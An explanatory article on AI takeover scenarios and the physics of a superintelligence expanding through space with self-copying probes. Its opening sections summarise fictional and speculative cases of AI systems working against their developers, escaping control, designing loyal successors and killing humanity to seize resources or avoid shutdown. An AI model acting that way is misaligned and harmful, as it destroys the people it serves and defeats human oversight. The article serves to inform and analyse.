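# What a superintelligent AI would do after taking over: expansion through the universe, and whether it must follow

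## What does it mean for an AI to take over the universe?

Some writers on AI risk expect that an AI that displaced humanity would expand beyond the Earth. It would take planets apart for material, surround the sun with machines that collect its light, and send spacecraft to other stars and then to other galaxies, until it was using everything within reach. Others think such an AI might stay small, spread without leaving visible traces, or stop acting altogether.

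An AI could take over only part of the universe. Space is expanding and nothing travels faster than light, so many distant galaxies are receding too fast for a spacecraft launched today ever to reach them. The region it could reach is called the *reachable universe*, and in practice, taking over the universe means taking over this region.

The discussion begins after a *takeover*, in which an AI gains lasting control of the Earth's future, in most of these stories by killing everyone. The likelihood of a takeover is a separate dispute, and even a reader who thinks it very unlikely can ask what would come next.

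### Three published scenarios

The oldest version is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom's 2003 philosophy paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers what could go wrong with a *superintelligence*, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. In one brief scenario, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in the goal system and builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. The machine turns first the Earth and then "increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. The reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips serve as the example because anyone is very unlikely to build such a machine, and because they carry none of the emotional weight of goals like curing cancer or winning a war.

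A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom's machine has paperclips as its final goal. In the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, the machine would also make itself more intelligent, but only because that would help it make more paperclips. Steel, sunlight and the planet Mars are instrumental in the same way. "Wants" need not imply feelings here, only that the machine reliably picks the actions that lead to the outcome. A *maximiser* is an agent that always prefers more of what it values. A paperclip maximiser would therefore always have a use for Mars, while a machine with the goal of making ten thousand paperclips may not.

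*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors, is a fictional timeline with two endings. In the "race" ending, AI expands into space. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its research AI, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2029 a joint system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Humans believe it guarantees peace. Robots build factories that build more robots. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. By 2035 its machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material and formed it into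 rings of satellites around the sun, while datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. The story ends there, with Alpha Centauri four light years away and the edge of the galaxy twenty-five thousand.

The dates are uncertain. According to a November 2025 note, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and their median estimates were somewhat later. They also compare guessing the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

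AI 2027 explains the motive for leaving the Earth briefly, in a footnote: "Why colonize space? For the resources." The footnote adds that if Agent-4 cared about keeping the Earth intact, it could get the material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, Agent-4 has a mix of goals from its training: to do impressive research, gain knowledge and resources, and preserve and increase the power of its many copies. In the scenario, some of these goals began as means to other ends. Gathering information and resources helped the earlier system Agent-3 with its tasks, training rewarded the habit, and eventually the system pursued them even when no task required it. An instrumental goal can therefore become a final one, and an AI that developed this way might seek resources even if it had no use for them.

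*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, follows a takeover scenario the furthest. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI named Sable escapes from the company that trained it and cripples humanity with an engineered plague. Three years after its escape, it understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself and rapidly becomes a superintelligence. It develops molecular machinery in about a week. Its new factories can double in number as often as once an hour. Waste heat soon limits growth, so Sable lets the Earth warm until the oceans boil and carry the heat away. Any humans still alive die when a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors around a star that captures much of its light, cuts off the sun. Sable turns the solid planets into computers, factories and interstellar probes.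 The probes repurpose other stars, and very distant alien civilisations eventually find their way blocked by galaxies that something from Earth has already claimed. Sable hurries throughout because the stars hold a finite supply of fuel and the galaxies are moving out of range.

In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the cosmic ending their best guess at what physics permits. They concede that the particular technologies are speculative, including star lifting, which draws hydrogen out of a star so that a reactor can fuse it more efficiently, and computers that run on the whole output of a star. They find it easier to predict that a superintelligence would end up near the physical limits than to predict which devices would get it there. They also wanted to convey the stakes, since they think a rogue superintelligence would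 very likely affect more than one planet. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that for the earlier chapters, set on Earth, they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events from among the plausible ones, and that the story could have jumped almost at once to its last chapter.

Both of their reasons for the ending concern what is possible and what is at stake, and neither shows that Sable would want the galaxies. According to SuperSummary, the book's coda presents only humanity's loss as a prediction. The wall of galaxies is a guess about what follows from that loss.

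The three stories differ a good deal in scale. The *Kardashev scale*, named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, ranks civilisations by whether they command the energy of a planet (type I), a star (type II) or a galaxy (type III). Humanity has not reached type I, and a finished Dyson swarm would put its builder at about type II. *AI 2027* ends somewhere on the way to type II, Sable passes type III, and Bostrom gives neither a limit nor a timetable. The AIs' aims also differ, from a single absurd goal to many research ambitions. But in all three stories the AI goes into space because space contains more matter and energy than the Earth does. Bostrom covers this motive in half a sentence and *AI 2027* in a footnote. The stories illustrate the expectation that an AI would expand, but the arguments for it have to come from elsewhere.

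### Four claims in one

The expectation has four parts, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The AI can expand. It needs a way to cross interstellar space and to build something at the far end. The usual proposal is the *self-copying probe*, or von Neumann probe: a spacecraft that arrives at another star, mines an asteroid there, builds copies of itself and launches them towards the next stars. If such probes always broke down on the way, an AI with an unlimited appetite would still remain at home.
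2. It wants to. An AI that could build the probes might have goals that one planet satisfies, or goals that have nothing to do with quantity.
3. It does not stop. An AI might begin to expand and later halt, for instance because it had found a way to give itself directly the reward signal that its training taught it to seek.
4. Something follows when it has finished. The universe will go on for a very long time after the last reachable galaxy has its probe. Copies that have been out of contact for a billion years may no longer share a goal, and some may have met machines from elsewhere.

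Evidence for one of these does little to support the next. We can calculate how fast a probe could fly without learning whether an AI would launch it. Even if we proved that resources are useful to almost any agent, we still wouldn't know whether the probe's engine would work. The published scenarios assume the first three and barely discuss the fourth, apart from the aliens at the end of Sable's story.

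The assumption of a takeover supports some of these claims more than others. An AI that has defeated humanity has no rival left on Earth and is presumably very good at planning and engineering, so it is easier to believe that it could build probes. Bostrom lists probes among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, alongside very powerful computers and an end to ageing. But we can infer much less about the AI's goals from a takeover. It might have removed humanity to turn the galaxy into paperclips, or only because people could switch it off, with no further plans.

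### Where the idea comes from

The idea has two sources, which long developed largely separately. Astronomers came to it through the *Fermi paradox*, the tension between the reasons to expect other civilisations and the lack of any sign of them. Our galaxy alone has around a hundred billion stars, many much older than the sun, yet nobody from any of them appears to have come here.

The name "Fermi paradox" is misleading. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, but he published nothing on the subject. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, used the recollections of the three colleagues who were at the table and still alive in 1984. He concluded that Fermi was doubting interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. Gray traces the argument to Michael Hart, who reasoned in 1975 that intelligent beings elsewhere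 in the galaxy would have colonised it by now, and concluded that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist." Hart had living colonists in mind and mentioned robots in only one sentence. In 1980, Frank Tipler applied the argument to self-reproducing machines, drawing on the mathematician John von Neumann's posthumously published theory. Tipler calculated that intelligent machines of this kind could explore or colonise the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cut off funding for NASA's search for alien signals in 1981.

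The second source is the literature on AI risk. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources. Bostrom named this thesis *instrumental convergence*. The paperclip story is older than all three works, so the idea of an AI spreading through space appeared in print some years before the best-known argument for it.

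Hart and Tipler infer from the absence of alien visitors that nobody exists who could have sent them, while writers on AI risk start with an AI on Earth and predict that it would build the same kind of probes. Each group now borrows from the other. Yudkowsky and Soares refer their readers to the economist Robin Hanson's model of expanding alien civilisations. Among astronomers, Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) extends the old argument from one galaxy to the whole universe. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports his suggestion that such probes might convert planets into material for computing without noticing what lives there, as the AI Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario.

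### What the arguments rest on

There is no direct evidence on any of this, because nobody has built a superintelligence or a self-copying probe, and astronomers have not found any built by aliens. The indirect evidence comes from decision theory, physics and the lack of any detected signs of alien civilizations.

The silence is hard to interpret. It might mean that no one has ever launched such machines, in which case an AI from Earth could be the first. It might also mean that machines of this kind do not spread, which would count against the scenarios above. Gray objects that the argument from silence depends on several things nobody has established: that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the galaxy quickly, that the Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that they would still be there millions of years later. Kipping grants that extra assumptions of this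 sort can explain the silence, but answers that a simple model is still worth having because its predictions are clear and the absence of visitors needs explaining in any case. He also notes that some familiar objections apply to living settlers but are much weaker for machines, which are the relevant case for an AI. A biological species may pass over a world that is not habitable enough, but a probe that needs only raw material has less reason to do so.

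Decision theory is the study of what an agent with given goals and beliefs ought to choose. Its results can be rigorous, but they depend on an assumed goal, and nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have. A proof about maximisers applies to an AI only if the AI is a maximiser. Physics is the most reliable of the three. We can use it to estimate the energy, speed and material that a launch would take, but not to show that any agent would choose to launch.

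## Could machines launched from one solar system reach other galaxies?

An AI that had just taken over the Earth could not send probes to other galaxies straight away. It would have to mine metal, build a launcher, and keep the mines and launcher working, and in most takeover scenarios no humans are left alive to help. So it would first need an industry in space that can repair and expand itself.

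*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), by the independent researcher Ivliev, splits this requirement into six abilities. An AI must plan and manage operations away from the home planet for long periods without human supervision. Robots must build and maintain things and, to some extent, repair themselves. The industry must turn local ice, metals and soil into supplies. It must make or refurbish at least some of its critical parts in space, including computer parts. Its data centres and control systems must run for centuries on local energy. It must also be able to launch probes to nearby stars with a meaningful chance that they arrive. Ivliev considers it enough for the system to copy some of its parts, scavenge others and carry spares, so it does not have to copy itself perfectly.

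By this standard humanity is at an early stage. It has space stations, robotic probes and prototypes of equipment for processing lunar and Martian material, but no machine that can repair or copy itself beyond Earth without supplies from home. Ivliev guesses that the threshold is 50 to 200 years away if AI and robotics keep improving, though he says nobody can predict it with confidence. A superintelligence might reach it sooner. In *AI 2027*, the fictional Consensus-1 builds rings of satellites around the sun within about five years of killing humanity, though it already has a robot economy when it starts.

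Some companies have announced plans in this direction. According to a public notice from the American communications regulator, the FCC (2026), SpaceX applied in January 2026 to operate up to one million satellites as an orbital data centre. The company called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) cites a European Space Agency count of 16,910 satellites in orbit. Ivliev reports that the satellite SpaceX unveiled in June carries about 120 kilowatts of computing, and that the longer-range plans include making solar panels on the moon and launching satellites into deep space from there with an electromagnetic launcher. He treats these plans as untested commercial ambitions. A million such satellites would use about 120 gigawatts, less than one part in a thousand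 trillion of the sun's output. They would also be built in factories on Earth, so they would not meet his threshold.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked through every stage of sending probes to other galaxies, from the first solar panel to the last launch. They were writing about the Fermi paradox. If humans could one day send probes to every reachable galaxy, then aliens in millions of other galaxies could have sent probes here. Their method, *exploratory engineering*, allows any machine that fits known physics and that people might plausibly build one day. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, and that machines can do any task a human can.

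The launches need a great deal of power, so the project begins with a Dyson swarm. Mercury supplies the material because it is close to the sun and rich in iron. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8×10^30 joules, about as much as the sun gives off in 80 minutes. The builders start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. The panels power mines and electromagnetic catapults, which throw material into space. Factories there turn half of it into thin mirrors, which concentrate more sunlight and send the power back to Mercury to speed up the mining.

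Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of this power goes to lifting material, and turning mined material into a working collector takes five years. On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors lifts about five million tonnes in five years, enough for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. Six rounds of growth at that rate would surround the sun. They calculate that the process would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet's material lifted in the last four years.

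The result does not depend much on the machinery's efficiency. If the machinery were a hundred times less productive, each round would still multiply the collectors by about seven, and the job would take roughly a century. Heat is a more serious problem. In the last four years, the builders would use so much power that Mercury's surface would become hotter than the sun's if most of the waste heat had to leave through it. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling the core might be difficult, but they leave heat out of their schedule. The AI would have to do most of the processing in space, or spread the work over many thousands of years.

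### Launching and stopping a probe

A rocket has to carry its own fuel and uses most of it to push the remaining fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore propose a fixed launcher, such as a powerful laser or a coilgun, which uses a series of magnetic coils to pull the probe along. They assume that half of the energy reaches the probe but don't specify the launcher's details.

The launcher's length determines how much acceleration a probe must withstand to reach a given speed. To reach 80% of the speed of light within the distance between the Earth and the sun, a probe would have to withstand about 40,000 times the Earth's gravity. Lowering that to 300 times the Earth's gravity would require a launcher more than a hundred times longer. That longer launcher would probably be a chain of separate stations, each switching on as the probe passed. A solid lump could withstand the higher acceleration,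 but a machine full of delicate instruments might need the longer launcher.

Only the *replicator* has to arrive, because it builds everything else from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their main evidence comes from biology. An acorn can weigh a gram, and it builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. They also consider an upper limit of 500 tonnes, taken from a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 using much more conservative technology. A few grams of material that stores information as densely as DNA could hold the blueprints, so data storage is not the obstacle.

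The launcher stays at home, so the probe has to brake by other means. The relativistic rocket equation gives the cost of braking with a rocket:

Δv = c · tanh[(w/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed to lose, c is the speed of light, w is effectively the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass that remains. For a fusion rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg put w at about 8.4% of the speed of light. Stopping 30 grams from 80% of light speed then takes a probe of nearly 14 tonnes. Because of the logarithm in the equation, an exhaust 10% slower would more than quadruple that mass. For a fission rocket, whose exhaust is slower, the same stop would take 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore assign fission rockets a lower speed, and reserve the highest speed for a rocket that annihilates matter with antimatter.

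The table gives their three designs. The last column assumes that the entire output of the swarm goes to the launches.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Mass per probe | Probes per galaxy | Furthest reach (light years) | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 2 | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
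| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 40 | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

### Where the six hours come from

A mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of (γ−1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1−v²/c²). At 80% of light speed, γ is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Since c² is about 9×10^16 in metric units, one kilogram moving at that speed has 0.67 × 9×10^16, or about 6×10^16, joules of kinetic energy. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the power that humanity controls at about 12 trillion watts, so humanity would need more than 80 minutes to supply that much energy. The sun, which emits 3.8×10^26 joules per second, gives off the same amount in less than a fifth of a nanosecond.

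Launching a 15-tonne fusion probe takes about 9×10^20 joules, 15,000 times as much as launching one kilogram. Sending two to each of 762 million galaxies would take 1.4×10^30 joules, an hour of the sun's output. Only a third of the sunlight becomes power, and only half of that power ends up in the probes, so the launches would require six hours of the sun's output.

With the 500-tonne replicator instead of the 30-gram one, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years rather than six hours, which is still very short compared with the journey.

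The AI could manage without the swarm. The sunlight that falls on the Earth, about 2×10^17 watts, would supply the energy for the same fusion launches in 1.3 million years, assuming the same losses. According to Ord, cosmic expansion puts about three galaxies a year out of reach, from a total of some 20 billion, so a delay of a million years would put only about 0.02% of them out of reach. It therefore hardly matters whether dismantling Mercury takes 31 years or 100,000. The argument depends instead on whether the probe can survive the trip, stop at the other end and rebuild an industry from raw rock.

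### Why speed matters so much

Ord calculates that the edge of the reachable universe is now about 16.5 billion light years away. He calls the region inside it the "affectable universe". The distance is based on where galaxies are today, so it does not grow as space stretches during a probe's journey. Only something moving at the speed of light could reach the edge.

A probe that always travelled at a given fraction of light speed would cover that fraction of the distance light could cover. It could go in any direction, so the region within its reach is a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. At 90% of light speed, a probe could reach 73% of the volume that light could reach. At half of light speed it could reach one eighth, and at a tenth only a thousandth, or about 20 million galaxies.

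A coasting probe doesn't get as far as one that holds a constant speed, because the expansion of space gradually reduces its momentum. At 50% of light speed, Ord's rule for constant speed gives a reach of 8.3 billion light years, while Armstrong and Sandberg, who include this effect, get 4.0 billion. At 80% the figures are 13.2 and 7.6 billion, and at 99% they are 16.3 and 13.3 billion. The number of galaxies a coasting probe can reach therefore grows faster than the cube of its launch speed. Going from 50% to 80% of light speed multiplies that number by 6.6, compared with 4.1 under the cube rule. By Armstrong and Sandberg's equations, a probe that launches at 90% and then coasts reaches about 9.5 billion light years. That covers less than a quarter of the reachable volume, compared with 73% at constant speed.

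To get around this, Ord suggests that a probe could break its journey into shorter trips and get back up to full speed after each stop. Galaxies are usually millions of light years apart, so the time spent at each stop would make little difference to the average speed. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer to aim directly at every galaxy from home, since a zigzag route takes longer and a long flight needs no more launch energy than a short one. This makes sense for probes at 99% of light speed, which lose little by coasting. At 80%, stopping on the way could add more than five billion light years to a probe's reach, but it would have to build a new launcher at every stop.

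Armstrong and Sandberg also count galaxies differently from Ord. They start from about 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, while Ord starts from about 400 billion of all kinds, so their totals would differ even if their distances were the same.

All these distances assume the standard model of cosmology, in which constant dark energy makes the universe's expansion accelerate forever. Ord warns that this is not settled. If the expansion turned out not to be accelerating, or if the acceleration faded, the limits he calculates might not apply.

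### Dust, and a heavier probe

At these speeds, a grain of dust can destroy a spacecraft. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe could survive an impact with the energy of a grenade, about 800 kilojoules. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram delivers that much energy.

"Eternity in Six Hours" calculates how many probes to launch at each galaxy from the average number of fatal collisions per trip. That average is dAρ, where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. A probe has a e^(−dAρ) chance of avoiding them all, so one success takes about e^(dAρ) launches. On the longest trip at 99% of light speed, dAρ is about 3.4, which means 31 launches, and the paper allows 40. If space held ten times as much dust, the exponent would be 34, and each of the furthest galaxies would need hundreds of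 trillions of launches. The paper names the dust and the efficiency of the rockets as the weakest parts of the design. It says that ten times as many large grains would make it difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies bound to ours by gravity.

The calculation also assumes a front of only one square centimetre. The working rocket could be wider, as long as the probe can fold itself up that tightly while it coasts. This may be possible for the five-kilogram antimatter probe. The fusion probe weighs 15 tonnes, and at the density of water it would form a needle 150 kilometres long. With a more ordinary front of one square metre, it would hit a few thousand dangerous grains on its longest journey. No number of spare launches would make up for those odds, so the fusion probe must be able to survive these impacts.

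Each probe would need a shield, which could make up most of the weight of a more cautious design. Suppose each probe weighs 50 tonnes, including a payload of about a tonne behind layers of protective plates. A magnetic field ahead of the probe deflects charged particles. The field can't deflect neutral dust, so a laser first strips electrons from the grains. Sensors detect larger objects so that the probe can steer around them. Components will still fail, so the AI sends between 100 and 1,000 probes to each galaxy instead of two.

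A 50-tonne probe travelling at 90% of light speed has about 6×10^21 joules of kinetic energy. By the method in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours*, coasting probes at that speed could reach about 1.5 billion galaxies. With the paper's figures for energy losses, the launches would use the whole output of the swarm for about five months at 100 probes per galaxy, or a little over four years at 1,000. The probes together would weigh less than a millionth as much as Mercury. So the AI could launch far heavier probes, and lose far more of them, than the paper allows for.

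Sending more probes helps only if their failures are independent. If each probe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving, a thousand launches will usually be enough. But if every probe has a part that wears out after a billion years, none will complete a longer trip, however many the AI sends.

### Lasting for billions of years

By Ord's figures, half of the reachable galaxies would take more than 30 billion years to reach even at the speed of light, and no machine has run for even a millionth of that time. Travelling at 99% of light speed would shorten the time that passes on board by a factor of only about seven, and the benefit shrinks as the probe slows down.

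Armstrong and Sandberg argue briefly that a probe that can stay inert between stars can probably stay inert for the longer trip between galaxies. They assume that it can repair any damage that does not destroy it. Ord lists the general strategies for surviving the trip: resistance to damage, self-repair and redundancy. He says that they would take very impressive engineering. Neither work shows that a particular material or circuit would last.

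The heavier design makes this problem harder in one respect, because its lasers, sensors and magnetic coils can break and have to work throughout the flight, while a sealed lump can stay inactive in the cold. The probe would need a store of raw material and a small workshop to make replacement parts, including the workshop's own. Slow radioactive decay could supply a little power for a very long time. On the fusion probe's route, dangerous impacts would come only once every few million years on average, which leaves plenty of time for repairs as long as the workshop still runs.

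Nuclear fuel also decays during the flight, which Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations leave out. Their fission rocket burns uranium-235, which has a half-life of 700 million years, so more than 99.9% of it would decay on a flight of eight billion years. The fusion reaction they use needs tritium, which has a half-life of about 12 years. A probe could make fresh fuel from longer-lived or stable materials shortly before it brakes, but it would have to carry the equipment, and under the rocket equation every extra gram that must come to a stop adds heavily to the fuel needed.

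A *magnetic sail* would avoid most of this trouble. A current in superconducting coils would create a magnetic field kilometres across, which would push against the thin charged gas in and around the target galaxy and slow the probe without fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the sail but leave it out of their designs to stay conservative. The heavier probe depends on it, because a rocket that could stop several tonnes from 90% of light speed would be enormous. The sail's drag weakens as the probe slows down, so a small rocket would still have to do the final braking.

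The probe also has to find its target. The AI would see a distant galaxy as it was billions of years ago, and the probe would arrive billions of years from now. Galaxies drift at hundreds of kilometres per second in addition to the expansion of the universe, so over ten billion years one can move several million light years, many times its own width. The AI could predict part of this movement, and a small course correction early in the flight would greatly change the probe's later position. The probe must still carry equipment to observe what lies ahead and steer. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for a little manoeuvring at the end and otherwise assume that a probe can find a suitable star.

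### Starting again from a seed

If the probe stops safely at an asteroid, it has to build an industry there with no help. The comparison with an acorn is less convincing here, because an acorn grows in soil, water and air that other organisms have spent a very long time preparing, and it makes only wood, leaves and more acorns. The replicator has to make mines, solar collectors, computers and launchers out of bare rock. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that the conditions would be harsher, but reply that the replicator would have tools that plants lack, such as lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. They show that a small object can grow into a large and complicated one, but not that 30 grams is enough for this job, so their figures for 500 tonnes are more useful.

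Some engineers are already working on the early stages of self-copying machines. Alex Ellery, quoted in Centauri Dreams, has 3D-printed electric motors of a kind that machines might one day make from material found in space, and he believes that self-copying machines are feasible. A reader commenting on the article objected that nobody knows whether a device made of real materials could survive the trip and keep making good copies of itself. The reader added that assuming sufficiently advanced builders doesn't answer this objection, because nobody knows whether anyone can become that advanced.

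Ivliev's partial self-copying would not be enough here either. A machine that cannot make its own processors can have them delivered if it is near a mature base, but a delivery to another galaxy would take millions or billions of years, so the probe has to carry or make everything it needs.

An AI could settle some of these doubts before it launched anything toward other galaxies. It could drop a seed on an asteroid near the sun and see whether a factory grew. It could fire dust at a shield, and brake test probes in the thin gas between nearby stars. It could not test whether a circuit would last ten billion years, so it would have to rely on theory and on sending many different designs.

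## How fast would self-copying probes fill a galaxy?

Because self-copying probes launch their own successors, a single launch could eventually put machines at every star in the galaxy. Published estimates of the time required range from under a million years to about 300 million years. Even the longest estimate is only about 3% of the galaxy's age, which is roughly ten billion years.

### Copying is fast, but the edge is slow

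Suppose the number of probes doubles every 600 years. After 37 doublings, or about 22,000 years, there would be more than 100 billion of them, enough for every star in the galaxy. But if they advance ten light years with each doubling, the furthest would be only 370 light years from home. At the density of stars near the sun, a sphere of that radius holds about half a million stars, so nearly all the probes would have no new star to visit.

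The doubling therefore soon stops everywhere except at the outer edge, where unsettled stars remain. From then on, the settled region grows only as fast as its edge moves. The number of settled stars rises with the cube of time at first. Once the region is as thick as the galaxy's disc, about 1,000 light years, it can only spread sideways, and the number rises with the square of time.

Each step outward consists of a flight and a period of building. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, give the speed of the edge in the simplest case:

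front speed = d / (d/v + T)

Here d is the length of each hop, v is the speed of the probes and T is the time between a probe's arrival and the launch of its first copy. If hops are 10 light years long, probes travel at 10% of light speed and copying takes 500 years, then each flight lasts 100 years and the edge advances 10 light years every 600 years, or at about 1.7% of light speed. Crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years takes 6 million years, with one million spent flying and five million copying. An AI starting from the Earth would need to cover only about 75,000 light years, which would take 4.5 million years.

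| Hop (light years) | Probe speed | Copying time (years) | Speed of the edge | Time to cross 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% of light speed | 500 | 1.7% | 6 million years |
| 10 | 20% | 500 | 1.8% | 5.5 million |
| 10 | 10% | 250 | 2.9% | 3.5 million |
| 10 | 10% | 5,000 | 0.2% | 51 million |
| 10 | 1% | 500 | 0.67% | 15 million |
| 100 | 10% | 500 | 6.7% | 1.5 million |

Doubling the probes' speed saves half a million years, while halving the copying time saves 2.5 million. Even at almost the speed of light, the probes would need 5.1 million years. Speed matters more than copying time only when each flight takes longer than the copying, which for these hops happens below 2% of light speed. Making the hops ten times longer helps a great deal, because the probes then stop to copy themselves a thousand times instead of ten thousand.

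The formula treats the stars as a row, each exactly one hop from the next. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also calculate the average speed when the target is at a random position within range. Many hops are then shorter, but copying takes just as long after a short flight. With this correction, the edge in the example moves at 1.3% of light speed and crosses the galaxy in about 7.7 million years.

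A population that keeps growing behind the edge soon runs into the same limit. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) discusses a calculation by McInnes. If a population grows by 1% a year at constant density, its volume must also grow by 1% a year, and its radius by a third of 1%. At a radius of 300 light years, a third of 1% is one light year, so the edge would have to move at the speed of light. Wiley finds that if the edge can move at only 5% of light speed, the population reaches the limit at a radius of 15 light years, after about 7,000 years. McInnes expects a civilisation that grows like this to collapse from overcrowding. Factories could avoid this if they stopped copying themselves once they had used the material around their star. Only those at the edge have to keep copying, and McInnes calculates that a civilisation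 growing this way could fill the galaxy in a few million years.

### From Hart to slingshots

The shortest well-known estimate excludes copying time. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, Hart assumed that ships travel at 10% of light speed and that building new ones causes no delay, and got 650,000 years. Allowing colonies some time to establish themselves raised the estimate to about 2 million years.

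Tipler's estimate is far longer because his rockets are far slower. He wanted to show that a civilisation could manage with rockets like ours if its probes could copy themselves. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes* gives his estimate as about 300 million years, which corresponds to the edge of the expansion moving at only 100 kilometres per second. Tipler was mainly interested in the cost, and Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his argument that the builders need only make enough probes for one to succeed in copying itself at another star. The probes then spread through the rest of the galaxy "with no further expense to the original species."

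Living settlers might take much longer than probes, since a colony has to grow before it can send out ships. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe a 1978 simulation by Eric Jones in which only well-populated systems launched ships, and the edge of the settled region moved at 6% of the ships' speed. In 1981 Newman and Sagan assumed slower population growth, and their estimates of the time to fill the galaxy approached or exceeded its age.

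Wiley argues that this delay disappears for a *computerised civilisation*, whose members are software. It could send explorers and settlers on the same ship, whereas people usually imagine fast robots exploring the galaxy first and settlers following slowly. On arrival, the colony would begin to fill the star system while factories next to it built the next ships. This fits an AI well, since the probe already carries its settler. If the AI also wants to take planets apart or surround each star with collectors, it can do so behind the expanding edge without slowing it. For self-copying probes in general, Wiley cites earlier estimates of 4 million to 300 million years.

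Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, describes the copying process in more detail. His replicator consists of robots that survey the system and gather material, a slow assembler that turns the material into parts, and a large factory made from those parts. The probe carries only the robots and the assembler. With its fuel it weighs about ten million tonnes, a figure he takes from Robert Freitas. Freitas's factory made one probe every 500 years, but Barlow notes that a colony could first spend longer building a bigger factory and then make a thousand probes. He settles on a copying time of 1,000 years.

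His probes fly at 1% of light speed and make hops of up to 100 light years. Each flight takes 10,000 years, so copying takes up an eleventh of the time, and the edge moves at ten elevenths of the probes' speed. Crossing the galaxy takes about 11 million years. These probes fly at a tenth of the speed of those in the first example and take twice as long to copy themselves, but they cross the galaxy in less than twice the time because they make a tenth as many stops.

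Most of Barlow's probes would not copy themselves. After the first million or so systems, each colony that continued the expansion would send out about ten complete probes and survey its other neighbours with simpler ones that lacked the assembler. This would reduce the number of copies by a factor of about 1,000. The approach makes sense for a civilisation that wants to know what is out there, but an AI that wanted the material itself would need a factory at every star.

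Probes as slow as ours could also pick up speed on the way. When a probe swings past a moving star, it leaves at the same speed relative to the star but in a different direction, so it can end up moving faster relative to the galaxy, while the star slows very slightly. *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012) found that such slingshots could shorten a single probe's journey by a factor of about 100.

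Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, repeated the experiment with probes that copy themselves. Their probes left at about nine kilometres per second, comparable to the Voyager spacecraft, and explored a simulated box of 200,000 stars. Without slingshots, a single probe needed about ten billion years and a self-copying fleet needed between five and ten million. Slingshots cut these times to about 100 million years for the single probe and about one million for the fleet. Nicholson and Forgan extrapolated to the whole galaxy and got roughly 100 million years without slingshots and 10 million with them.

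The simulated fleets waste a lot of time at the end. Every probe instantly learns which stars the others have claimed, and the first free probe can claim one of the last stars even when a busy probe is much closer. In the slingshot runs, reaching the last 1% of the stars nearly tripled the total time. Nicholson and Forgan suggest giving each star to the nearest probe instead.

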